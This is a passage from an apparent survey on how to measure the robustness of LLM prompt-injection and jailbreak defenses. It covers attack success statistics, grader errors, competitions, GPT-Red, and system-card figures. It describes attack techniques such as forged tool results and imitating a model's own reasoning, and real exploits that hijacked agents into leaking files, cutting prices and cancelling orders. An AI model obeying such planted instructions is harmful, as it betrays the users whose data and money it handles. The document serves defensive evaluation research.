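The table pairs an early result for each defense with a later one. More than one thing changed between the two results in both Circuit Breakers rows, so neither row isolates a single cause.

| Defense | Earlier ASR | Later ASR | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 5.9% | 100% | different technique |
| Circuit Breakers, embedding attack | 9.6% | 100% | better search and more responses checked |
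| Circuit Breakers, text attacks | 8.3% | 51.7% | people instead of programs, and more turns |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 0.0% | 11.8% | injection acts at a later turn |
| JBShield | 0% | 47% | better-designed attack objective |

Greater attacker access does not explain any of these failures. The red-teamers had less access than some of the programs they outperformed, and the in-context prompt that beat R2D2 90% of the time, unlike GCG, needed no gradients. JBShield's attackers had full access both times.

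The original papers also contained warnings. HarmBench reported that PAIR and TAP often beat R2D2, and Zou and colleagues mentioned that they had focused on single-turn conversations. Schwinn and Geisler point out that the low ASR Zou and colleagues reported for embedding attacks was suspicious, because unrestricted attacks of this kind had always succeeded in other fields. JBShield is the hardest case for a reader, because the paper included adaptive attacks that failed, and only a better attack could show that those attacks were weak.

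These failures had different causes and need different repairs. Training on more kinds of attack might have helped R2D2, and training on longer conversations might help Meta-SecAlign. JBShield needed a new decision rule, because an attacker had to defeat only one of its two signals. For the embedding attack on Circuit Breakers, the test needed repair first. So far, only the developers have reported SecOPD's 9.0% and RTV's 7%, as was the case for R2D2's 5.9% in February 2024.

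## Attack attempts, sample sizes and grading errors

RTV's 7% and SecOPD's 9.0% depend on the test as well as the defense. The same defense would get a different number with more attempts per case, different cases or a different grader.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attack on our email assistant works with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, so one failure has no bearing on the next try. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

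$$\text{ASR}_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1%, an attacker with 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, yet the company could truthfully advertise an ASR of 1%.

The formula assumes that every case is equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that 5% of cases break with probability 0.2 per attempt and the rest never break. The single-attempt ASR is still 1%, since 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, but the ASR over repeated attempts can never rise above 5%.

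| Attempts per case | All cases equally vulnerable | Only 5% of cases vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| 25 | 22.2% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 5.0% |

A reader therefore can't work out the ASR after 100 attempts from a single-attempt ASR. If attempts on each case are independent, the formula gives an upper limit, and the true figure depends on how unevenly the vulnerability is spread across cases. Testers can measure it only by attacking the same cases repeatedly.

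### Attackers who learn from failure

Attackers who revise their attacks violate the independence assumption in the other direction, because their later attempts are better than their earlier ones. Jain and colleagues measured this in a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Its 21 scenarios include a coding assistant that holds another user's password and a conference reviewer who receives forged scores. An LLM attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier replies, while the defender starts each round with no memory. Three models played both roles, in 945 contests total. The table shows what each defender's ASR would have been if the test had stopped earlier.

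| Last round counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The overall rate was still rising at round 15, so these rates are not upper limits. In the first round, attackers won 3 of the 945 contests. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would win 4.7% of contests, but attackers actually won 11.4%. Three successes are too few for a firm comparison, but a separate experiment isolates the effect of learning. In three of the scenarios, attackers given 15 attempts won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none when they could not.

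In another experiment, the ASR fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defender could also remember earlier rounds. "Fifteen attempts" can mean fifteen messages in one conversation or fifteen fresh conversations, which are often easier for the attacker because the defender can't remember the earlier attempts.

### Nine configurations over hundreds of rounds

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran much longer tests in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and had an LLM attacker try to extract them, sending ten messages per round and reworking the most successful ones. The attacker and the chatbot both used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The study covers nine configurations, including one with no defense, and more than 20,000 attacks.

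After 25 rounds, only the undefended chatbot had revealed everything. The sandwich defense, which puts security rules at both ends of the prompt, had leaked a harmless fragment in one of 250 attacks (0.4%). Deep and colleagues then continued each test until a leak was nearly complete or 500 rounds had passed. Five defenses that had looked fairly good broke:

| Defense | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
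| Screening of incoming messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Marking user input as data | 84 |
| Ranking instructions by priority | 247 |
| Sandwich defense | 277 |

By round 277, the sandwich defense's leak rate had risen to 3.8%. Deep and colleagues warn that tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can make a defense look much better than it is. Their results suggest that even 100 rounds are too few, since two of the five defenses would have passed a test of that length.

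The figures in the table aren't enough to rank the defenses, because each appears to come from a single run. Suppose a defense has a 1% chance of breaking in each round. About a third of its runs would end by round 39, and 6% would last beyond round 277. The same defense could therefore have produced both the first and the last result.

Two configurations had no recorded leaks in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. Both included an output filter, a program that blocks any reply containing a piece of the secret instructions. But the grader also looked for pieces of the instructions, so the filter removed almost exactly what the grader counted. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both components miss encoded and paraphrased secrets, so a reply containing an encoded secret would have passed the filter and counted as no leak. The result is good evidence that the filter stops verbatim leaks, but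 almost no evidence about other leaks. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

### What GuardrailAgent's adaptive tests measured

Defense papers often include a section on adaptive attacks, but these attacks can be quite weak. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a jailbreak defense that keeps learning from new examples. One component compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks. If it finds no close match, a second compares the prompt with summaries of 30 papers on jailbreak techniques. A third checks the model's reply. Together they detected 93.9% of jailbreaks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B. The researchers chose this small, weakly protected model so that its own refusals would not hide the guard's effect.

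In the first adaptive test, the researchers added five well-known injection suffixes to the jailbreaks to try to confuse the LLM that runs the guard. The guard detected 93.1% of incoming jailbreak prompts without a suffix, and between 85.9% and 93.1% with one. The results support the researchers' conclusion that no suffix reliably took control of the guard, but the share of missed prompts doubled in the worst case, from 6.9% to 14.1%. The suffixes were also fixed texts from a 2024 benchmark, so nobody designed them for this guard or revised them after a failure.

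In the second test, the attacker did know part of the defense. A program replaced words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, using the first component's similarity score as feedback, and stopped once the prompt got past that component. Of 1,440 prompts, 232 got past the first component, but only 48 also got past the second, and 20 (1.4%) produced a harmful answer. The unmodified jailbreaks had succeeded 4.9% of the time.

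This shows that avoiding a match with known jailbreaks isn't enough to defeat the whole system. It is weak evidence about the best attacker, who would be unlikely to choose an attack that works less often than leaving the jailbreak unchanged. The program never tried to fool the second component or to preserve the jailbreak's effect. An obvious next test would be to keep revising each prompt until it passed every component and the model gave a harmful answer. Chang and colleagues describe their adversary as "powerful and unconstrained", but neither test used an attacker close to that description.

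### How much 40 tasks can show

In the PIPETTE experiment on training data, attackers hijacked the agent on 19 of 40 tasks against a defender trained on one generator's attacks, and on 11 of 40 against a defender trained on another's. The 95% confidence intervals, computed by the Wilson method, are 32.9% to 62.5% and 16.1% to 42.8%. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The two intervals overlap, and Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two separate samples, gives a p-value of about 0.1. This means that if the two defenders were equally robust, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

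But both defenders faced the same 40 tasks, so these aren't separate samples. In a paired comparison, only the tasks where one defender failed and the other held help show which is better. The tasks that only the first defender failed must outnumber those that only the second failed by eight, but the published totals aren't enough to work out either number.

| First defender failed alone | Second defender failed alone | p-value (exact McNemar test) |
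|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 19 | 11 | 0.2 |

The same totals can therefore be strong evidence or hardly any. Papers could settle such questions by publishing the result for every task.

Even the paired test treats the 40 tasks as independent. According to He and colleagues, each task combines a user's request with an attacker's goal, and in one of the four simulated workplaces, all ten tasks share the same attacker's goal. The 40 tasks have only 17 different goals among them, so a defender that happens to be good at resisting one common goal does better on several tasks at once.

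A measured ASR of zero is also uncertain. If the true ASR is $r$, the chance of seeing no successes in 40 independent cases is $(1-r)^{40}$. This falls to 5% when $r$ is 7.2%, so a result of 0 out of 40 is compatible with a true ASR of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. Showing with the same confidence that the ASR is below 1% takes 299 cases without a success.

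He et al. report one such zero. A search program hijacked the undefended Llama agent on 3 of 40 tasks and the PIPETTE version on none. The upper bound for the PIPETTE version is nearly as high as the undefended agent's 7.5%, so this comparison alone is only weak evidence that the defense helped. Their evidence on other models is much stronger. With GPT-OSS-20B, another search program succeeded on 37 of 40 tasks before the training and 4 after it.

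These bounds apply to the cases in the test and others like them. He et al. chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked in them on an undefended model, so the result, which they describe as a stress test, isn't an estimate for all tasks.

### Thousands of prompts, few independent tests

Suppose the makers of our email detector test it on ten techniques, each in 500 wordings, and it catches every wording of nine techniques and none of the tenth. It has caught 90% of 5,000 attacks. Treating the attacks as independent gives a confidence interval that extends less than one percentage point on either side. But all 500 wordings of each technique gave the same result, so the test effectively has only ten observations.

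Usually the results within a technique are similar without being identical. Statisticians then calculate an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of attacks, $m$ is the number of wordings per technique, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results are within a technique. If $\rho$ is 0, all the attacks count as independent. If $\rho$ is 1, as in the example, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of techniques.

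GuardrailAgent's 1,440 prompts come from applying nine attack methods to 160 harmful requests. The detection rate was 98% or higher for six methods, 93.8% for one, and 78.1% and 75.6% for TAP and PAIR, in which an LLM keeps rewriting the request. These nine rates give a $\rho$ of about 0.17 and an effective sample size of about 53. If all 1,440 prompts were independent, the interval around the overall detection rate of 93.9% would extend about 1.2 points on either side. With the nine methods as the units, it runs from about 86% to 100%.

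Even this interval is optimistic, because it treats the nine methods as a random sample of those attackers will use. Chang and colleagues took them from existing benchmarks, and four rely on fixed templates or simple encodings. If TAP and PAIR had made up a larger share of the prompts, the same defense would have scored below 93.9%.

Testing more wordings of an attack technique helps measure how reliably a defense handles that technique, but it can't reduce the uncertainty about techniques that the test leaves out.

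### Errors by automated graders

An automated grader's mistakes change the ASR in a predictable way. Let $t$ be the true ASR, $c$ the share of real successes that the grader recognizes, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

$$\text{reported ASR} = c\,t + f\,(1-t)$$

*ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents a jailbreak attacker, compares three LLM graders with human labels on 300 conversations. The best grader counted about 12% of failures as successes and missed about 15% of successes. If the true ASR is 50%, these errors nearly cancel and the measured ASR is 48.5%. If the true ASR is 3%, the measured ASR is 14.2%. *ATTCK-R* gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points, but at these error rates the error is that small only when the true ASR is between roughly 35% and 54%. A grader that is adequate for evaluating a strong attack can therefore be useless for evaluating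 a strong defense.

Other graders make the opposite error. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) ran four graders on the same 596 human-labeled responses. The first was a classifier that the HarmBench team had trained for grading, and the other three were general chat models given a short grading instruction. The last column below, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the ASR a paper would have reported with each grader.

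| Grader | Share of its "successes" that were real | Share of real successes it found | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The three chat models are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a frontier model would probably do better. The classifier had an advantage because its makers validated it on the set these responses come from. Still, a defense paper that used the last grader could have reported an ASR of 3% when people judged 45% of the same responses harmful.

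Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the grader's precision, the figure in the second column. This works only if real successes are about as common as in the set used to measure the precision. The HarmBench classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. At that rate, a defense with a true ASR of 3% would have a reported ASR of about 18%, and Gao's correction would lower this only to 15%. Solving the formula above for $t$ gives the right answer if the grader's error rates are the same for the defended model. They may not be, because a plain refusal is easier to grade than a half-compliant answer. It is safest to have people label a sample of the defended model's responses.

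*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests graders on difficult responses. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four models and had people label 6,642 responses that one grader had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, 5,205 were harmless. (The percentages printed beside the counts are swapped, but the distribution of scores supports the counts.) On a balanced subset, four other graders did little better than guessing. This result doesn't measure graders' accuracy in ordinary use, because the sample excluded every response that the first grader considered safe, including most plain refusals.

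The study also explains why grading errors distort results more as attempts increase. Most papers count a case as broken if the grader flags any one of the attempts. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, a completely robust model will appear broken in 63% of cases after 1,000 attempts at each. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a prompt, fell from strongest to weakest after the researchers corrected for the grader's precision. Checking every apparent success by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did, avoids such errors.

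Grading by fixed rules instead of an LLM's judgment also involves choices. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successes in their 945 contests under one set of rules, and 152 under a broader set that also searched refusals and quotations for forbidden information. Successes against Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 25 to 48, and those against GPT-5.4 only from 30 to 34, which reversed the two models' ranking. The broader rules also count replies that repeat something the attacker supplied, so they aren't simply better. An earlier conference abstract by Jain and colleagues reported rates of 8.3% to 19.0%, which correspond to 121 successes. The 13 extra successes apparently come from contests that ended early on events that don't meet the final criterion.

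### Low attack success through lost work

Even when a grader judges every attack correctly, a defense can look better than it is, because an agent that stops working can't be hijacked. Measuring benign utility doesn't always reveal this. In tests by He and colleagues, the PromptGuard detector reduced the ASR of a simple injection on a small Qwen agent from 25.2% to 0%. With no attack present, the agent completed 63.9% of its tasks, slightly more than without the detector.

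Under attack, however, the share of user tasks completed fell from 46.0% to 19.5%. When the detector finds an injection, it discards the whole document, including the information the user needs. An attacker can therefore disrupt the agent by planting any text that sets off the detector. The PIPETTE agent held the same attack's ASR to 0.24% and completed 57.1% of the tasks, so a low ASR doesn't require losing that many tasks. Papers should report the share of tasks completed under attack, called utility under attack, along with ASR and benign utility.

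### False alarms when attacks are rare

A false positive rate of 1% sounds small, but its cost depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose our email assistant reads 10,000 messages a day, of which 10 contain injections. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless messages will catch 9 injections and raise about 100 false alarms. Only about 8% of its alarms are real. In general,

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d+(1-b)\,f}$$

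where $b$ is the share of messages that contain attacks, $d$ the share of attacks that the detector catches, and $f$ its false positive rate. On a test set that is half attacks, the same detector would be right in 99% of its alarms.

In this example, catching every injection would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8% to 9%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 15%. When attacks are rare, the false positive rate largely determines whether it is practical for people to check the alarms.

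GuardrailAgent's F1 score of 95.8% comes from a test in which 59% of the prompts were attacks. It flagged 16 of 1,000 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 1.6% (95% interval 1.0% to 2.6%). If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, about 5.5% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. That estimate assumes users' harmless prompts resemble the test prompts, which the researchers generated with ChatGPT.

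False alarms also accumulate within a single task. If an agent reads 50 harmless documents to answer one question, and the detector independently has a 1% chance of flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39%.

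## Human red-teaming and reports on deployed models

Most of the tests described so far involved models that researchers could download or defenses they had set up themselves. Most people instead use commercial models that run on the developer's servers, behind safeguards that the developer only partly describes and can change at any time. Outsiders learn about the robustness of these systems mainly from public competitions, testers paid by developers, and the safety reports that developers publish with new models.

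These sources cover the systems people use, and competitions bring in attackers with ideas that no researcher had. But their results are hard to interpret. Suppose the makers of our email assistant offer $10,000 to anyone who can make it forward a private message to a stranger, and nobody claims it within a month. The assistant may be very robust, or perhaps only thirty people tried, the best attackers were busy with a contest that paid more, or somebody found an attack and didn't report it. Unless the company reports how many people took part and how hard they tried, the unclaimed prize is weak evidence that the assistant is robust.

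### A recurring competition on prompt injection

The security firm Gray Swan runs a public competition on indirect prompt injection. It built the competition with the UK AI Security Institute, the institute's US counterpart, and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Contestants try to make an agent do something harmful that can't be undone, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, the competition had six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

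Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, turned contestants' successful attacks into a benchmark. The released version has 41 scenarios. The agent uses tools in 18 of them, writes code in 15 and operates a computer in 8. As Damianakis and Psounis describe it, each scenario starts partway through a conversation, and an LLM simulates the tools' responses. A program checks whether the agent took the harmful action. In many scenarios, an LLM judge also checks whether the agent hid the injection and the action from the user. An attack counts only if it meets all the criteria.

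The concealment rule makes a successful attack more serious, because a user who sees that the assistant has sent money to a stranger may still be able to call the bank. It also lowers the ASR, because an attack that sends the money but leaves a visible trace counts as a failure in these scenarios. The same attack would count as a success in AgentDojo.

To build the benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates and sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, which gave 2,679 attacks. The limit keeps the easiest scenarios from dominating, but it also hides how easy they were, since nine attacks may have been drawn from nine successes or several hundred. Damianakis and Psounis list 27 strategies from the competition, such as forged tool results and fictional settings, but the nine attacks for a pair could all use the same one.

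### What a replay of old attacks measures

Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the competition against their new models, according to Damianakis and Psounis. Each attack worked on some earlier model, so the replay measures how well attacks transfer from the competition's models to a new one.

This favors the successors of strong models. Suppose contestants broke model A many times in every scenario but broke model B only three times. The benchmark would contain 369 attacks that worked on A (nine in each of 41 scenarios) and three that worked on B. If B's developer fixed none of its weaknesses, and its successor resists every attack that worked on A, the successor will fail on 3 of 372 attacks, or 0.8%.

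Contamination is another problem. Dziemian and colleagues published the testing software but withheld most of the attack texts. Each participating developer gets all the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models (those anyone can download), and the UK and US institutes get everything. Withholding the rest is reasonable, since published attacks would help criminals and would soon end up in training data. But a developer is free to train its next model on the attacks it received. Replaying those attacks on that model would then resemble the same-source tests described earlier, and outsiders can't tell whether a developer has trained on them.

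Outsiders can ask for an evaluation on the full benchmark, or use the released scenarios to write attacks. Damianakis and Psounis did the latter with the open model Qwen3.6-35B. AgentDojo's standard injection broke none of the 41 scenarios. Of the two trained attackers from the techniques section, PIMiner broke 16 scenarios with up to 65 attempts each, and Climbing the Hill broke 15 with up to 100.

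Prizes also influence which attacks people submit. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the shortest working attack in each challenge earned $200, and anyone who found a shorter one could take the prize away. Contestants therefore had a reason to trim attacks that already worked instead of looking for new techniques.

All of these scenarios are simulations. Reflection reports that it is taking part in a three-week bounty, also organized by Gray Swan, in which people attack both agents and the software that runs them in production. The bounty should reveal weaknesses that simulated tools can't have.

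### People against GPT-Red

Human attackers are expensive, and they produce too few attacks to train a model on. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, argue that models trained on such small collections quickly overfit to the attack patterns in them. Their answer at OpenAI was to train a model to do the attacking. GPT-Red and a varied group of defender models learn at the same time, in a loop that looks roughly like this:

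1. The system picks a task, a defender and a place where the attacker may put text, such as one search result or one file.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises.
3. Automatic checks reject a final attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The defender works on the task with the final attack in place.
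5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

Without the last condition, a defender could learn to be safe by doing nothing. The variety of defenders also matters, because GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender, as PISmith and RL-Hammer did in the experiments described earlier.

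OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a blog post about the same work, compares GPT-Red with human red-teamers on a replica of Gray Swan's competition. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%.

GPT-Red is clearly a strong attacker, but the 13% may be a poor measure of what people can do. In the same setting, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human red-teamers with a single attack and no practice on the target, so the human figure is not a demanding standard. The post also doesn't give the number of attempts behind either percentage. GPT-Red was trained to use feedback that outsiders rarely get, including full transcripts of the defender's work and often its token probabilities. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, people did better than a search program, even though only the people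 had to let the agent finish the user's task. The attackers, targets and scoring differed too much for either result to settle whether people or programs are better attackers in general.

### A defender that moved second

Once GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for the training of GPT-5.6. By OpenAI's count, the direct injections that GPT-Red writes now succeed just 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the new model. (In a direct injection, the user writes the attack and tries to override the developer's instructions.)

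In Mądry and colleagues' formula the attacker moves last, but here the defender was trained last. GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red's training ended before GPT-5.6 existed. GPT-Red is still an iterative-adaptive attacker, because it can revise an attack after seeing GPT-5.6 resist it, but it hasn't been trained against GPT-5.6. OpenAI's tests on environments held out from training are good evidence that the robustness carries over to new situations. A successor to GPT-Red, trained against GPT-5.6, would be a much better test of whether it carries over to a new attacker. OpenAI says it will keep training stronger versions of GPT-Red.

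OpenAI averages the success rate over all of GPT-Red's attempts, which gives a smaller number than the share of scenarios broken at least once. A rate of 0.05% is one success in 2,000 attempts. At that rate, 1,000 attempts per scenario would break about 39% of scenarios if all were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent. The share would be far lower if the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios.

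The headline figure of 0.05% also doesn't apply to our email assistant, because the injections that threaten it come from third parties. OpenAI says its latest model scores above 97% against third-party injections on several benchmarks for developer tools and browsing. That is a good result, but the failure rate could still be nearly 3%, which is nearly sixty times the headline figure.

The most convincing sign of progress is that attacks imitating the defending model's own reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but work less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this technique, which works by getting the model to mistake the attacker's text for its own earlier thoughts. OpenAI also reports that the training did not affect ordinary capabilities and says it tested for unnecessary refusals, but its post gives no figures for either.

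### How developers state robustness

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 warns that fixed datasets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", because a model may do well on established patterns and still be vulnerable to new ones. Developers have therefore started to report results against adaptive attackers, with the number of attempts. The figures below give the share of scenarios or attacks that succeeded within the stated number of attempts.

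| Model | Test | Attempts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | tool use, any technique | 150 | 40% |

Readers can't use these figures to rank the models, because the scenarios, attackers and budgets all differ. The figures do show how much ASR depends on the setting. VentureBeat, which reports the figures for Opus 4.6, adds that the model had an ASR of 0% in a coding environment. Someone who read only the coding result would not have known that an attacker with 200 attempts could usually hijack the model when it operated a graphical interface.

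The Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Its title refers to a different result, in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of dividing 3 by the number of cases, zero successes in 129 independent scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. This is excellent for a browser agent but still some way from "solved" for a product that millions of people might use. According to the same article, OpenAI had conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

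A stated attack budget doesn't help much if the denominator of the attack success rate (ASR) is unclear. In a post about its browser extension, Anthropic gave an in-house attacker 100 attempts per environment and computed the ASR as a percentage of attacks, not of environments. Suppose there are 50 environments and the ASR is 1%, so 50 of the 5,000 attacks succeeded. All 50 may have happened in one badly protected environment, or the attacker may have broken every environment once, which would be much worse for an operator. Anthropic describes this attacker as adaptive, but the attacker tries and combines techniques already known to work, and developers are best prepared for those.

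Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is the source of the earlier comparison between a Gemini model's 60% survival against a general attacker and its 36% survival against one confined to a single technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite the result and specify that the target was Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it isn't a score for Gemini 4 Argon. The scenarios involved tool use, the general attacker had 150 attempts, and the confined one had to forge turns of the conversation. Google deserves credit for publishing a number that makes its own general test look weak. It also rewards its automated red-teamer for finding new ways to manipulate a model rather than new wordings. However, it hasn't published the list of techniques or the share of them that the red-teamer covered, so outsiders can't tell which other techniques might produce a similar drop.

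### A gap that training opened

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its system card. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), shortens this to "more resistant". But the card's summary also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

One such weakness came from the safety training itself. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic trained the model to recognize injections in tool results, and early versions then became more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the conversation. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned where injections appear as well as what they look like, much as SecAlign learned to ignore whatever came last. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus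 5.5*, lists the released model's treatment of pasted text among the behaviors that developers may need to handle.

For our email assistant, this means that a stranger's message could be harmless when the assistant fetches it from the inbox but dangerous when the user pastes it into the chat and asks what it means. A benchmark that places every injection in a tool result would show an improvement and miss the new problem. Anthropic found the problem because it also tested injections in the user's messages, and it published the result, which is a good reason to read the whole card and not only the table of scores.

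Claims about jailbreaks are harder to assess. Anthropic guards its strongest models with classifiers that block dangerous requests. In a post about Claude Fable's safeguards, Anthropic explains that it can set these classifiers to also block some harmless and low-risk requests. This safety margin gives more protection but causes more false positives. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic is using a wider margin than usual while it works on the false positive rate, and it reports no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak".

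That statement does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and its strength as evidence depends on how hard people searched for jailbreaks. It also describes the system with the wide margin. If Anthropic later narrows the margin without improving the classifiers, some attacks that the classifiers now block will get through, but the operator will still see the same model name and system card.

### Four attackers and Claude Haiku 5.5

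Most defenses in the earlier sections collapsed under serious attack, but Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, held up when Damianakis and Psounis attacked it with four adaptive programs in 97 AgentDojo scenarios. The table compares the results with those for Qwen3.6-35B. The attempt counts are for Haiku, and most attackers had a different number against Qwen.

| Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Haiku scenarios broken | ASR on Haiku | ASR on Qwen |
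|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed injection | 1 | 4 of 97 | 4.1% | 10.4% |
| AutoDojo | 30 | 4 of 57 | 7.0% | 62.2% |
| PIMiner | 50 to 200 | 5 of 97 | 5.2% | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 100 | 5 of 97 | 5.2% | 84.1% |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 529 | 6 of 97 | 6.2% | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, refining one injection | 601 | 6 of 97 | 6.2% | 68.2% |

AutoDojo can't run AgentDojo's workspace suite, which supplied 40 of the 97 scenarios, so its 7.0% is calculated over fewer scenarios. No attacker broke more than six scenarios, and none broke any in the workspace suite.

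The contrast with Qwen makes this good evidence of progress. On Qwen, moving from one fixed injection to an adaptive attacker raised the ASR from 10% to as much as 84%. On Haiku, hundreds of attempts per scenario added only one or two scenarios to the four that the fixed injection had already broken. Since the same programs defeat Qwen, a current open model, their failure on Haiku can't be explained by broken software or by scenarios where no attack could work.

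Among the few successes, AutoDojo's four are odd because they all came from a single text that stated the attacker's request without any trick. Haiku may have treated a plain request as acceptable in those scenarios. If so, better resistance to manipulation wouldn't help there, and the model would need to be more careful about whose requests it carries out.

The result is still a lower bound on what an attacker could do. With six successes in 97 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for AutoPI's own success rate runs from about 3% to 13%. AutoPI, PIMiner and AutoDojo all wrote their attacks with a 35-billion-parameter open model, and Climbing the Hill used one with 4 billion parameters. A stronger model might write better attacks, and GPT-Red would be an obvious candidate, but OpenAI keeps it private. Damianakis and Psounis left out attacks that optimize individual tokens, and they couldn't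 afford to test the strongest commercial models.

They compare Haiku's 6.2% with the ASR of 95% or more that Nasr and colleagues achieved against several published defenses, and suggest that a frontier model trained to resist injections is stronger than any of those defenses. This may well be true, although they note that the attackers and budgets were different. It would fit the earlier result that GPT-5 Mini with no defense resisted the search attack better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with most defenses.

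### Attacks on systems in use

A benchmark fixes where the attacker's text appears and which action counts as harm. In a deployed product, the attacker can look for a combination of the two that nobody thought to test.

Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an assistant with access to users' files, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor found a way to steal confidential files from it with a hidden injection, VentureBeat reports. No actual theft was known. The finding doesn't contradict the Haiku result, since the product, the task and the route into the system were all different, and one working attack doesn't show how many others failed. But one working attack is enough to expose a user's files, and outside researchers found this one within days even though Anthropic had long been testing its models against injections.

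OpenAI arranged a similar test on an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated copy to practice on, then let it attack the real agent. GPT-Red got an expensive item marked down to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and canceled another customer's order. The practice copy was crucial because GPT-Red could make all its mistakes there, where a company that relies on noticing failed attacks would not have seen them.

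Developers respond to such discoveries by patching. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for exploits against the company's browser agent so that OpenAI can fix them before criminals find them. Google does the same for its office software, using teams that simulate attacks and a growing catalog of new ones. This helps the operator, but a published figure can go out of date very quickly. In tests by two outside firms, GPT-5's ASR fell from 89% to below 1% within two weeks of patching, according to VentureBeat. If the firms repeated their original attacks, the second figure may only show that OpenAI had blocked those attacks. Attacks written after the patch would show whether it had fixed the underlying weakness.

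## Defenses whose protection follows from their design

The evidence in the earlier sections comes from samples of attacks, so an untested attack could still succeed, however strong the attackers were. A few defenses rest instead on an argument that, under certain assumptions, some kind of harm can't happen whatever the attacker writes. The reader then has to check the assumptions and find out which harms the argument leaves out, but doesn't have to judge how new the test attacks were.

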